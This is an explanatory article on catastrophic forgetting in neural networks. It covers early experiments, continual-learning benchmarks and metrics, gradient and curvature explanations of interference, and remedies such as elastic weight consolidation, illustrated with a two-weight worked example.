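# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks, and the use of network growth, replay and complementary memories against it

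## What catastrophic forgetting is and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is the large and often abrupt loss of earlier abilities in an artificial neural network when its developers train it on something new. For example, a network that has learned to name bird species and then trains for a while only on pictures of fish may label nearly every bird as some kind of fish. Psychologists first demonstrated the effect around 1990, in networks of a few dozen units. The effect persisted as networks grew, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the current wave of research to two 2013 studies that found it in modern deep networks.

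Forgetting is the main obstacle to continual learning, in which a network learns from data whose distribution changes over time while keeping earlier knowledge. When new data arrive, training on them alone damages what the network has already learned, and even continued training on old and new data together often gives disappointing results. Van de Ven and colleagues report that companies therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, despite the computing cost.

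### Training all at once and training in sequence

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its units are arranged in layers, and each connection between units has its own weight. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the layer below by the weights of their connections, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the layer above. The weights store what the network learns in training. They start out random, so an untrained network gives random answers.

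To train the network, a programmer first chooses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's answers lie from the correct ones over a set of examples. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight, an algorithm by the name of backpropagation works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient, and each step moves all the weights a little way against it:

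w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Computing the gradient over millions of examples at every step would take far too long, so each step uses a small batch. This works only if the batch resembles the full dataset, which is why programmers shuffle the data first. A batch of shuffled handwritten digits contains a few examples of most digits, and its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the full set. If one step makes the network better at recognizing 7s but worse at recognizing 1s, training on the 1s in the next batch or two will correct the error.

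Now suppose that the network trains on task A and then on task B. Training first lowers the loss on A, L_A, and then starts from the resulting weights to lower the loss on B, L_B. L_B does not measure performance on A, so a training step that lowers it can ruin that performance, and there are no further examples of A to correct this. Training on the shuffled union of the two tasks lowers L_A + L_B instead, and the same network can then learn both. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, this shows that forgetting is not simply due to a lack of capacity.

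### The first demonstrations

Researchers in the 1980s knew that new training would disturb old knowledge, but they hoped the damage would be mild. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed otherwise, using simple sums. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network they used, which had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit switched on three neighbouring input units, so 3 and 4 had two units in common and 3 and 7 had none. McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no mistakes. They then switched to the 17 "twos" facts (2+1 to 2+9 and 1+2 to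 9+2).

After one pass through the twos, the network answered 57% of the ones correctly, and after two passes it answered 30% correctly. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell to 20% within five learning trials, 1% after five more, and zero by fifteen trials. The network even got 1+2 and 2+1 wrong at the start of the second phase, although these problems belong to both sets.

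Because people forget too, McCloskey and Cohen compared their network with human subjects from a 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood. The subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list only gradually, and could still recall more than half of it once their learning of the second had levelled off. McCloskey and Cohen gave their network an equivalent pair of lists, with an extra input that signalled which list was in question. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got a single item on the second right, though it learned every pair when trained on both lists together. McCloskey and Cohen tried varying the number of hidden units and the learning rate, training the first list for longer and freezing some of the weights, but none of these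 changes reduced the forgetting enough.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar collapse in recognition tasks, where a person studies a list of items and must later tell them apart from items that were not on it. Ratcliff modelled this with networks that learn to reproduce each input at their output, treating a close match as a sign that the item is familiar. The networks saw the items one after another, as people do, and rapidly forgot well-learned items as new ones came in. With more learning, their ability to tell old items from new ones also either declined or went up and down, whereas people get steadily better at this the longer they study, as Kortge (1990) notes in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with some prior knowledge and one with a context signal, but none solved the two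 problems.

The amount of forgetting measured depends a good deal on the set-up. Kortge trained a standard network on 15 random patterns in turn and saw much less forgetting than Ratcliff had. He attributed the difference to Ratcliff's use of small starting weights and of activations from 0 to 1, which make the network's internal patterns more alike. But the milder result held only for unrelated patterns. When Kortge made all the patterns distortions of one prototype, forgetting was, if anything, more pronounced in a larger network.

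Hetherington and Seidenberg raised a more basic objection. They repeated the arithmetic experiment and saw the same drop, from 16 correct answers out of 16 to an average of 2.8 after five passes through the twos. When they put the ones back into training, the score rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and to 97.5% after five. When they trained the network on the ones together with a new set of "threes", it did about equally well on both for the first five passes, but over the first 25 it made significantly fewer errors on the ones. Some of the old knowledge was evidently still in the weights, even though the network's answers no longer showed it. They also doubted that any child learns arithmetic in separate blocks. In their last simulation they introduced new problems gradually while phasing out earlier problems, and the network still got 91% of the ones right 35 passes after it had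 last trained on them.

That result is a fair correction to the claim that such networks cannot learn in stages at all. But the problem remains, because the gentler schedule depends on bringing back old examples, and a system that has lost its old data cannot do that. Lost knowledge is also not always easy to recover. French reports that later work found cases where relearning was not quick.

French also describes a case in which animals seem to forget as the networks do. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, took as long to switch back to 40 as they had taken to switch to 8. Rats that had learned both delays together switched between them quickly. French thinks one reasonable reading of the first result is that learning the 8-second delay completely erased the 40-second one, though he leaves open how far this extends to other animals.

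### Stability and plasticity

A learner needs stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to take in new knowledge. Either is easy to achieve alone. A lookup table that only adds entries is perfectly stable, but it cannot generalize to new cases. A network with frozen weights is also stable, but it can learn nothing more. Ordinary gradient training is close to the opposite extreme, since it fits whatever data it is currently given. Achieving both is hard because measures that reduce forgetting often make new learning worse.

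How much of each a system needs depends on what it has to do at test time. The usual example is Split MNIST, which divides MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9). The network trains on one pair at a time. The same five tasks can be used for three different tests.

| Setting | What the network gets with an image of a 5 | What it must answer | Score from guessing |
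|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The image, and the fact that it comes from the pair 4 and 5 | 4 or 5 | 50% |
| Domain-incremental | The image alone | First or second digit of its pair (here, even or odd) | 50% |
| Class-incremental | The image alone | Which of all the digits so far | 10% after all five pairs |

In the task-incremental setting, a developer could train five separate networks and use the right one each time. Forgetting would then be zero by construction, so van de Ven and colleagues see the challenge as doing better than separate networks by using what is learned on one task to help with another. Domain-incremental learning keeps the question fixed while the inputs change. Class-incremental learning also requires the network to tell a 4 from an 8, although it never saw the two together in training.

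All three tests usually use sharp boundaries between tasks. In a task-free version, the chance of each digit appearing rises and falls gradually, and the network gets no signal that the task has changed.

### Measures and baselines

The common measures all come from one table of accuracies. Let a(i, j) be the accuracy on task j just after training on task i, and let T be the number of tasks. Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the end of training:

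Average accuracy = (1/T) × Σ a(T, j), for j = 1 to T

Forgetting compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the best the network ever reached on it before the last round of training:

Forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [max a(i, j) − a(T, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1, with the maximum over i = j to T − 1

Backward transfer takes as its starting point the accuracy just after the network learned the task:

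Backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [a(T, j) − a(j, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1

A negative value means that later training worsened performance on earlier tasks, and a positive value means that it improved performance. Van de Ven and colleagues describe such improvement as especially hard to achieve with deep networks. An invented example with three tasks shows how the numbers relate.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
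|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90% | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 94% | 92% | – |
| After training on task 3 | 62% | 82% | 96% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (62 + 82 + 96)/3 = 80%. Task 1 fell from its best score of 94 to 62, and task 2 fell from 92 to 82, so forgetting is (32 + 10)/2 = 21 points. Backward transfer is ((62 − 90) + (82 − 92))/2 = −19 points. The two differ in size because training on task 2 raised the task 1 score from 90 to 94, and only the forgetting measure includes the loss of that gain.

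A network can have low forgetting without learning anything new. If a developer freezes the network after task 1, so that it stays at 90% there and guesses at 50% on the other two, its forgetting and backward transfer are both zero, but its average accuracy is 63%. The table also doesn't measure the fast relearning that Hetherington and Seidenberg found. A network that scores 12.5% on an old task gets the same mark whether it would need five more passes or five hundred to recover the skill.

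Whether 80% is a good average depends on how hard the tasks are, so researchers compare it with two baselines. The lower one is usually sequential fine-tuning, which trains on each task in turn without protecting earlier ones. On Split MNIST in the class-incremental setting, a network that ends up answering only "8" or "9" can be perfect on the last pair and still average no more than 20%. The upper baseline is usually joint training on the mixed data of all tasks, although the problem doesn't allow access to all the data at once. If sequential fine-tuning averaged 50% on the invented tasks and joint training 95%, a method that reached 80% would have closed two thirds of the gap.

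### The families of remedy

Most proposals for closing that gap fall into a few families, and van de Ven and colleagues group them in much the same way. Weight penalties add a term to the loss that discourages changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Distillation lets the weights change but trains the network to keep producing the outputs of its earlier version. Some methods change the gradient descent step, for instance by removing the part that would raise the loss on an earlier task. Others use separate parts of the network for separate tasks, and network growth supplies those parts by adding neurons, layers or modules during learning. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into training on the new one. Template-based classifiers keep a prototype or a small model of each class and assign a new image to the class whose template fits it best. Designs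 based on the theory of complementary learning systems pair a fast learner of single episodes with a slow learner of general structure, the roles the theory assigns to the hippocampus and the neocortex.

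## Why gradient training overwrites earlier knowledge

### What one training step does to the old task

A training step on task B moves the weights from w to w − η∇L_B(w). If the step is small, its effect on task A is easy to work out. Take the slope of L_A with respect to each weight, multiply it by the distance that weight has moved, and add up the results:

Change in L_A ≈ −η ∇L_A(w) · ∇L_B(w)

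The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products. The step on B also lowers A's loss when the dot product is positive, but raises it when the dot product is negative. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls the first case synergy and the second interference.

However, a network that has just finished training on A sits close to a minimum of L_A, where the gradient of L_A is nearly zero. The formula then predicts almost no damage, whatever B is. To find the damage one has to go a term further, to the curvature of the loss, as Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues did in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020). If training on B shifts the weights by a total of Δw from A's minimum, then

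Change in L_A ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L_A, which describes how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The loss rises steeply in some directions and stays flat in others, where the weights can move a long way without raising it. For a shift of a given length, the loss rises most when the shift lies entirely along the direction of highest curvature. If λmax is the curvature in that direction and ‖Δw‖ is the length of the shift, L_A rises by at most ½ λmax ‖Δw‖².

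This approximation uses the curvature at A's minimum, but training on B may move the weights far from that point. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an exact version for any smooth loss by replacing H with an average of the curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Points near the old weights count most in this average.

### An example with two weights

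A network with two weights and no hidden layer is enough to produce the effect. Its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2. Task A consists of the input (1, 1) with target 2, and task B of the input (1, 0) with target 0. With half the squared error as the loss,

L_A = ½ (w1 + w2 − 2)² and L_B = ½ w1²

Suppose that training on A has ended at the weights (1, 1), which solve it exactly. The gradient of L_B is (w1, 0), so training on B alone shrinks w1 and never touches w2. With a learning rate of 0.1, it goes like this:

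| | w1 | w2 | Output on A (target 2) | L_A | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| After one step on B | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.005 | 0.9 |
| After two steps on B | 0.81 | 1 | 1.81 | 0.018 | 0.81 |
| End of training on B alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| End of mixed training on A and B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At the start A's gradient is zero, so the first small rise in L_A comes entirely from curvature. By the second step A's gradient is (−0.1, −0.1) and B's is (0.9, 0). Their dot product is −0.09, which gives a first-order estimate of 0.009 for the rise in L_A. The actual rise is 0.013, and curvature accounts for the difference. Over the whole of training Δw is (−1, 0) and every entry of H is 1, so ½ Δwᵀ H Δw is exactly 0.5, the final value of L_A.

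The weights (0, 2) solve both tasks, so lack of capacity can't explain the forgetting. In mixed training, A's output drops below 2 as w1 falls, and the resulting error on A raises w2 until the weights reach (0, 2). Training on B alone doesn't make this correction because it doesn't use the error on A.

Moving the weights in a straight line from (1, 1) to (0, 2) keeps A's loss at zero, because they add up to 2 at every point along the way. Störk proves that in linear models like this one, an update leaves A unharmed only if it is orthogonal to all of A's inputs, which here means it lies along (−1, 1). Gradient descent on B instead moves along (−1, 0), the shortest path to a solution of B. For some pairs of tasks, no harmless path exists. If B had the input (1, 1) and target 0, no weights could satisfy both tasks.

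Forgetting also depends on how much the inputs overlap. In this network, the gradient for an example is its error times its input, so the dot product of two gradients is the product of the two errors times the dot product of the two inputs. The dot product of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) is 1. If A had the input (0, 1) instead, the dot product would be 0. B would then train only w1 and A would depend only on w2, so training on either task would not change the output for the other.

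### The sharpest directions in deep networks

A deep network has millions of weights, and its loss is nearly flat in most directions, so Mirzadeh and colleagues expected their bound to be loose. If B's updates are roughly random with respect to A, they should mostly miss the few steep directions.

Their experiments did support the role of curvature. They trained networks on handwritten digits and then on the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a fixed way, a test called permuted MNIST. For each task they used either an ordinary training recipe or one meant to end in a wide, flat minimum. The flat recipe combined dropout, which switches off random units during training, with small batches and a high learning rate that decays. The forgetting score was 19.4 when both tasks used the ordinary recipe and 1.6 when both used the flat one. It was 4.8 when only the first task used the flat recipe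 and 12.5 when only the second did. The shape of the old task's minimum evidently mattered more than how the network learned the new task.

The assumption about random updates held up less well. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the direction of updates in three kinds of image network, using the first two tasks of a ten-way split of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Nearly 10% of the new task's update (in squared length) fell on the steepest 0.06% of the old task's directions. As a result, the updates caused about a thousand times as much forgetting as random steps of the same size would have. The same happened when the old task was to classify images and the new task was to judge the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the tasks' data cannot be the whole cause. The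 dot product of the gradients explained little of the damage and sometimes predicted an improvement.

Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment between B's gradient and A's curvature to the weights learned on A. In each layer, these weights amplify a few directions and almost cancel the rest. Backpropagation computes B's gradient through these weights, and A's curvature also depends on them, so both end up in the same few directions. A single-layer network has no other layers for the signal to pass through, so the alignment stays at its minimum.

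Peng and colleagues tested this explanation directly. They took a method that already restricts the direction of updates and added a restriction that removes more of the alignment. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, backward transfer improved from −8.4 to −1.4 points, although neither the size of the updates nor the overall curvature fell. The mathematical proof covers only networks without nonlinear functions, and only the first step of training on a new task made by randomly rotating the old one.

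### Which layers change most

In a deep network, tasks overlap mainly through the features the hidden layers compute. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) looked for the layers responsible for forgetting in three common image network designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes each, and gave each task its own output layer on top of a shared body.

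They first compared each layer's responses to the same images before and after training on the second task. The early layers barely changed, while those near the output changed a great deal. Freezing the lowest few layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it. After training on both tasks, they reset some layers to their values from the end of the first task. Restoring the highest layers of the shared body raised accuracy on the first task substantially, while restoring the lowest layers raised it much less.

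The results were similar in a second test, based on CIFAR-100, where the categories stay the same between tasks but their contents change. For instance, "medium mammals" might contain foxes and porcupines in the first task and possums and raccoons in the second.

Despite these findings, early layers can be fragile. *Layers Matter* (2026) measured the curvature of the loss layer by layer in two pretrained networks, and in one of them, a vision transformer, the first layer had by far the greatest curvature. But the damage depends on both the curvature and how far the weights move. A sensitive early layer can survive if the new task requires little change to its weights, and the edges and textures it detects are presumably useful for most tasks with photographs.

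Replay and elastic weight consolidation, a weight penalty, are very different remedies, but both stabilized the later layers. A network can also avoid forgetting when its weights change. When Ramasesh and colleagues rotated the second task's features until they no longer overlapped with those of the first, the final layer's weights changed a lot and the network forgot nothing.

### The output layer's bias towards recent classes

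A further problem arises in class-incremental learning, where all classes share one output layer. Each class has an output unit, whose score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's features plus a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of class k is

p_k − y_k

where p_k is the probability that the network assigns to class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others.

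In the network that learns birds and then fish, y_k is 0 for every bird class throughout the fish phase, so the slope for a bird score is always positive and every step pushes that score down. In joint training, the bird pictures would push it up again. Each step also lowers the bird unit's constant. If the last hidden layer turns negative values into zero, as in many image networks, each step also lowers every weight from an active feature to the bird unit.

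Suppose a network gives a picture of a sparrow a score of 5 for "sparrow" and 2 for "trout". If training on fish lowers the constant added to the "sparrow" score by 2 and raises the one added to the "trout" score by 2, the scores become 3 and 4, and the network answers "trout". Its features may still separate the two animals, and shifting the constants back would correct the answer.

This bias cannot be the only cause of forgetting. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each task had its own output layer, and training on the second task did not change the first task's output layer, yet accuracy on the first task still fell sharply. A new output layer can also do harm because it starts from random weights and sends poorly directed gradients into the shared layers. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained only the new output layer for up to five passes through the data before training the rest, the network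 forgot less and learned the new task about as well.

### Why moderately similar tasks can be worst

Ramasesh and colleagues found that similarity between tasks can either reduce or increase forgetting. When a network first learned to tell two objects apart, such as ships and trucks, learning a second pair of objects caused less forgetting than learning a pair of animals. But when the first task included two animals and two objects, a second task about objects caused more forgetting of the original objects than of the animals.

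Their explanation uses a simplified network whose features stay frozen after the first task, so that only the final layer goes on learning. A step on the new task then changes the network's score for an old image x by

Change in score = −η × Σ [overlap of x with x′] × [slope of the loss at x′]

with the sum running over the new images x′. The overlap is the dot product of the two images' features, which plays the same role as the dot product of the inputs in the two-weight example. If old and new images have no features in common, the old answers can't change. If the new task is identical to the old one, the features overlap fully, but the error is already small and more training does no harm. The damage is greatest somewhere in between, where the images share features but need different answers.

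This also accounts for the conflicting results. Training a network only on objects doesn't push it to represent animals differently, so all the tasks overlap and the less similar one causes more forgetting. A network trained on both has separate features for them. Ramasesh and colleagues added an "other" category of assorted images to the first task to encourage separate features, and this sometimes reduced forgetting. They then blended the old data with the new in varying proportions, and forgetting peaked at intermediate blends.

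In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) studied the same effect at the level of single units. They trained a small "student" network to imitate two "teachers" in turn, each a fixed network with one hidden unit. The student had two hidden units and separate output weights for each teacher, so it could have matched both perfectly.

After the first task, one of the student's units matched the first teacher and the other was nearly idle. If the second teacher was unrelated to the first, the idle unit learned the new task and the trained unit barely changed. If the teachers were identical, the trained unit continued to match them. If they were partly similar, gradient descent used both units. It moved the trained unit partway towards the second teacher because this reduced the error quickly, which worsened the unit's match with the first.

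To look for the same pattern in real images, Lee and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and switched off its hidden units one at a time. Performance on the first task depended mostly on one or two units, and these units tended to matter more for the second task when the two tasks were more similar. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism works unit by unit in larger networks, where groups of units may have this role instead.

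Moderately similar tasks remained the hardest case for the student even when it also trained on an example from the first teacher at every step. In this case, training the student from scratch on both teachers gave better results than continuing from its solution to the first task.

With more than two tasks, their order also matters. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* derives from a linear model, and confirms on image data, that neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar and that the sequence should run from the least to the most typical task. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) compares orders by the curvature of each task's loss in the direction of the next task. The order with the highest total curvature led to the least average forgetting. The two-task formula would suggest the opposite, so it is a poor predictor of forgetting over a whole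 sequence.

### A theory of task relations

"Similarity" covers several things here, and Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, measure each one separately. They call these measures order parameters, a term from statistical physics for a quantity that summarizes the behavior of a system with a huge number of parts.

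Their theory averages over all the weight settings that fit the new task's data, with a penalty on distance from the previous weights, rather than following gradient descent step by step. Most of the results assume a very strong penalty, so that the network fits the new data with the smallest possible change to its weights. Training on B did the same in the two-weight example, where (0, 1) is the closest solution of B to (1, 1). The theory therefore predicts the forgetting that remains after a simple form of protection.

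When all tasks share one output layer, three numbers describe a pair of tasks:

- γ_feature measures how far the features of the two tasks' inputs overlap, whatever the correct answers are.
- γ_RF measures how far the tasks rely on the same features to reach their answers. RF stands for "relevant features".
- γ_rule measures how far the tasks use those shared features in the same way.

In a simplified version of the theory, where the hidden layers keep their random starting weights, the error on the first task after training on the second is

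Forgetting = 2 (γ_RF − γ_rule)

Forgetting is low when both numbers are high, because the tasks apply the same rule to the same features. It is also low when both are near zero, because the tasks rely on different features. It is high when the tasks apply different rules to the same features. With invented values of 0.8 and 0.7, the formula gives 0.2. It also gives 0.2 for 0.1 and 0, but 1.4 for 0.8 and 0.1. This explains why forgetting peaks at moderate similarity and why two tasks can share many inputs without conflict.

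Shan and colleagues tested the formula on tasks they built from CIFAR-100 images with random labels. They varied how many images two tasks had in common, how many of those mattered for the answer, and how many had their labels reversed. The formula predicted forgetting accurately, and γ_feature made no difference. The formula also worked on standard sequences of split and permuted image datasets, and networks trained by gradient descent behaved in a broadly similar way.

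Over long sequences of equally related tasks, forgetting of the first task rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Even when the first switch between tasks caused little forgetting, the way forgetting developed afterwards could vary widely. It levelled off early at a low level when the tasks were similar, but built up slowly to a higher level when they were dissimilar.

Networks with a separate output layer for each task behave differently. Their behavior depends on the load α, the number of training examples per task divided by the number of units in the hidden layer. As the load increases, the network passes through three regimes separated by abrupt changes, which physicists call phase transitions.

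| Load | The old task | The new task |
|---|---|---|
| α below 1 | No forgetting, because the hidden weights need not change | The network learns it, except when α is close to 1 |
| α between 1 and a critical value α_c | No forgetting, although the hidden weights change | The network fits the training examples but fails completely on new ones |
| α above α_c | Partial forgetting | The network learns it and handles new examples |

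A fourth order parameter, the overall similarity γ_sim, determines the critical load:

α_c = 1/γ_sim²

In permuted MNIST with 5% of the pixels shuffled, γ_sim is 0.81 and the predicted critical load is about 1.5. With 15% shuffled, γ_sim falls to 0.56 and the predicted critical load rises to about 3.2. In both cases, behaviour changed abruptly at the predicted point. With all the pixels shuffled, γ_sim is close to zero and the critical load is too high to reach in practice.

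In the middle regime, the network remembers the old task perfectly, but its earlier learning ruins its performance on the new one. Shan and colleagues call this catastrophic anterograde interference. It can occur as early as the second task, whereas the loss of plasticity that Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) describe in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* develops gradually over long training. Measuring only forgetting would be very misleading here. A weaker penalty on changing the weights gave a reasonable compromise, with some forgetting and decent performance on both tasks.

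The main calculation for separate output layers covers only two tasks and one hidden layer. Simulations with gradient descent and with longer task sequences reproduced the three regimes, but all these simulations used small image datasets.

### Is the old knowledge erased?

Hetherington and Seidenberg's 1989 finding that networks relearn old material quickly suggests that some old knowledge survives in the weights. The two-weight example shows how it can. After training on B, the weights are (0, 1) and the error on A is 1. An untrained network with both weights at zero would have an error of 2. The difference comes from w2, which training on B did not change. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step on A cuts the error by a fifth, so relearning A takes about three fewer steps than learning it from zero.

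Deep networks can relearn quickly too. Ramasesh and colleagues trained image networks for 90 passes on one of two CIFAR-10 tasks, 90 on the other, and 90 more on the first. Accuracy on the first task fell sharply during training on the second, then recovered quickly when training on the first resumed. The ResNet even became more accurate on the first task than a network trained on that task alone for all 270 passes.

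They also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the hidden layers' responses to the old images, leaving the network as it was after forgetting.

| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After training on the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Probe of the hidden layers after forgetting | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
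| Probe of an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The probe recovered between 83% and 96% of the lost accuracy. A probe relied mostly on the final layers before forgetting and more on earlier layers afterwards, which fits the finding that the later layers change most.

So new training does not completely erase the old knowledge in these networks, but the probe may overstate how much survives. The comparison with an untrained network shows that not just any large set of hidden responses would give this result. Features learned from the second task's photographs might still help with the first task's classes, in which case some of the "recovered" knowledge was never a memory. A comparison with a network trained only on the second task would settle this.

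Both the probe and the relearning also need labelled examples of the old task, so neither helps a system whose old data are gone.

### Width, depth and pretraining

Studies disagree on whether wider networks forget less. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the width of their three designs, changing the number of weights by roughly a factor of ten. Wider networks did better on each task, but the percentage drop in accuracy on the first task hardly changed. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2021 study by Mirzadeh and others found that wider and shallower networks forget less.

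The theory of Shan and colleagues is one way to reconcile these results. In this theory, adding units lowers the load, and forgetting stops once the load falls below the critical value. But if a network has far more training images than features, even a large increase in width may leave the load well above that value. Half of CIFAR-10 is 25,000 training images, while the standard version of the VGG network had 128 channels in its last stage. This comparison is rough because the theory deals with simpler networks. Shan and colleagues cite earlier reports that larger networks forget less as support for their predictions about width and depth.

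The studies disagree more sharply over depth. In Shan and colleagues' experiments with a shared output layer and one to nine hidden layers, deeper networks always forgot less after a single switch of task. The advantage shrank over long sequences of tasks, and an intermediate depth may forget least. Peng and colleagues found that depth strengthens the harmful alignment between new updates and the directions in which the old task's loss rises steeply, which would favour shallow networks, as in the 2021 study. The two theories describe different kinds of training. The hidden weights hardly change in Shan and colleagues' very wide networks, whereas the alignment Peng and colleagues describe arises because training reshapes those weights. Networks in practical use learn their features, so Peng and colleagues' finding about depth is probably more relevant to them.

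Pretraining, which means first training a network on a large general dataset, seems to reduce forgetting. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) reports a 2021 finding that networks forget less when they start from pretrained weights than from random ones. The explanation given is that pretraining steers later tasks towards flatter minima, which would reduce forgetting according to the curvature formula. Peng and colleagues conjecture that pretraining helps a network learn later tasks by making it respond more strongly to new training in the few directions that mattered most for the pretraining task, and more weakly in the others.

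## Protecting old weights in a network of fixed size

Training on task B damages task A when it moves the weights in directions where A's loss rises steeply. To discourage such moves, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC adds a penalty that pulls each weight back towards its old value, most strongly for the weights that matter most to A. Research on mice partly inspired the method. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged for months, and the mouse loses the skill if experimenters erase them.

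### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities in the light of new evidence. They treat training as a search for the most probable weights θ given the data. If the data consist of two independent parts, D_A and D_B, then

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − constant

The first term on the right is B's loss with the sign reversed. The second describes how probable each setting of the weights is after training on A, and it contains all the information that A's data can contribute. A system that kept this distribution could therefore discard A's data.

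For a deep network the exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. The Gaussian is centred on θ*_A, the weights at the end of training on A, and is narrow in directions where A's loss rises steeply. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the penalty grows with the square of the distance from θ*_A.

The Fisher information matrix supplies the steepness. To estimate it, one feeds the network old inputs, draws a label for each from the network's own predicted probabilities, and computes the slope of that label's log probability with respect to every weight. Each entry of the matrix is the average product of two of these slopes. Near a minimum the matrix matches the Hessian, but it needs only first derivatives. For a network with millions of weights, the full matrix would fill several terabytes. EWC keeps only the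 diagonal, which has one number F_i per weight, the average squared slope. The loss for task B becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

where λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

On permuted MNIST, a network trained without any protection for its old weights forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones.

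In a harder test, the network played sets of ten Atari games in turn, with returns to earlier games. Each game added at most one point to the total score, awarded for play at human level or better. The total stayed below one without the EWC penalty. With the penalty, the network learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. The system also kept a short-term store of recent play for each game, so the test did not isolate learning without stored data.

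To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher values did less harm than evenly spread noise, so the values do help identify which weights matter. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, did as much harm as the noise that mostly spared high-Fisher weights. The estimate therefore understated the importance of some weights.

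### What the diagonal leaves out

The two-weight example shows what EWC loses by keeping only the diagonal. Training on A ended at (1, 1), and every entry of A's Fisher matrix is 1, like its Hessian. The EWC loss for task B is therefore

½ w1² + (λ/2) [(w1 − 1)² + (w2 − 1)²]

Nothing here moves w2 away from 1, and w1 settles at λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty | w1 | w2 | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 0) |
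|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Diagonal, λ = 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Full matrix, any λ above 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Changing λ only shifts the error from one task to the other. With the full matrix, the penalty is (λ/2)(w1 + w2 − 2)², which is λ times A's own loss, so training reaches (0, 2) and solves both tasks. The off-diagonal entries show that lowering w1 does not raise A's loss if w2 rises by the same amount. The diagonal entries show only that changing either weight by itself raises A's loss.

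The loss of this information matters in real networks too. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, kept the interactions between weights in the same layer by approximating each layer's part of the matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices. A small network with this penalty learned 50 versions of permuted MNIST in sequence with an average accuracy over 90%, almost as good as joint training. Diagonal penalties did much worse, and no value of λ balanced the first task and the latest one well.

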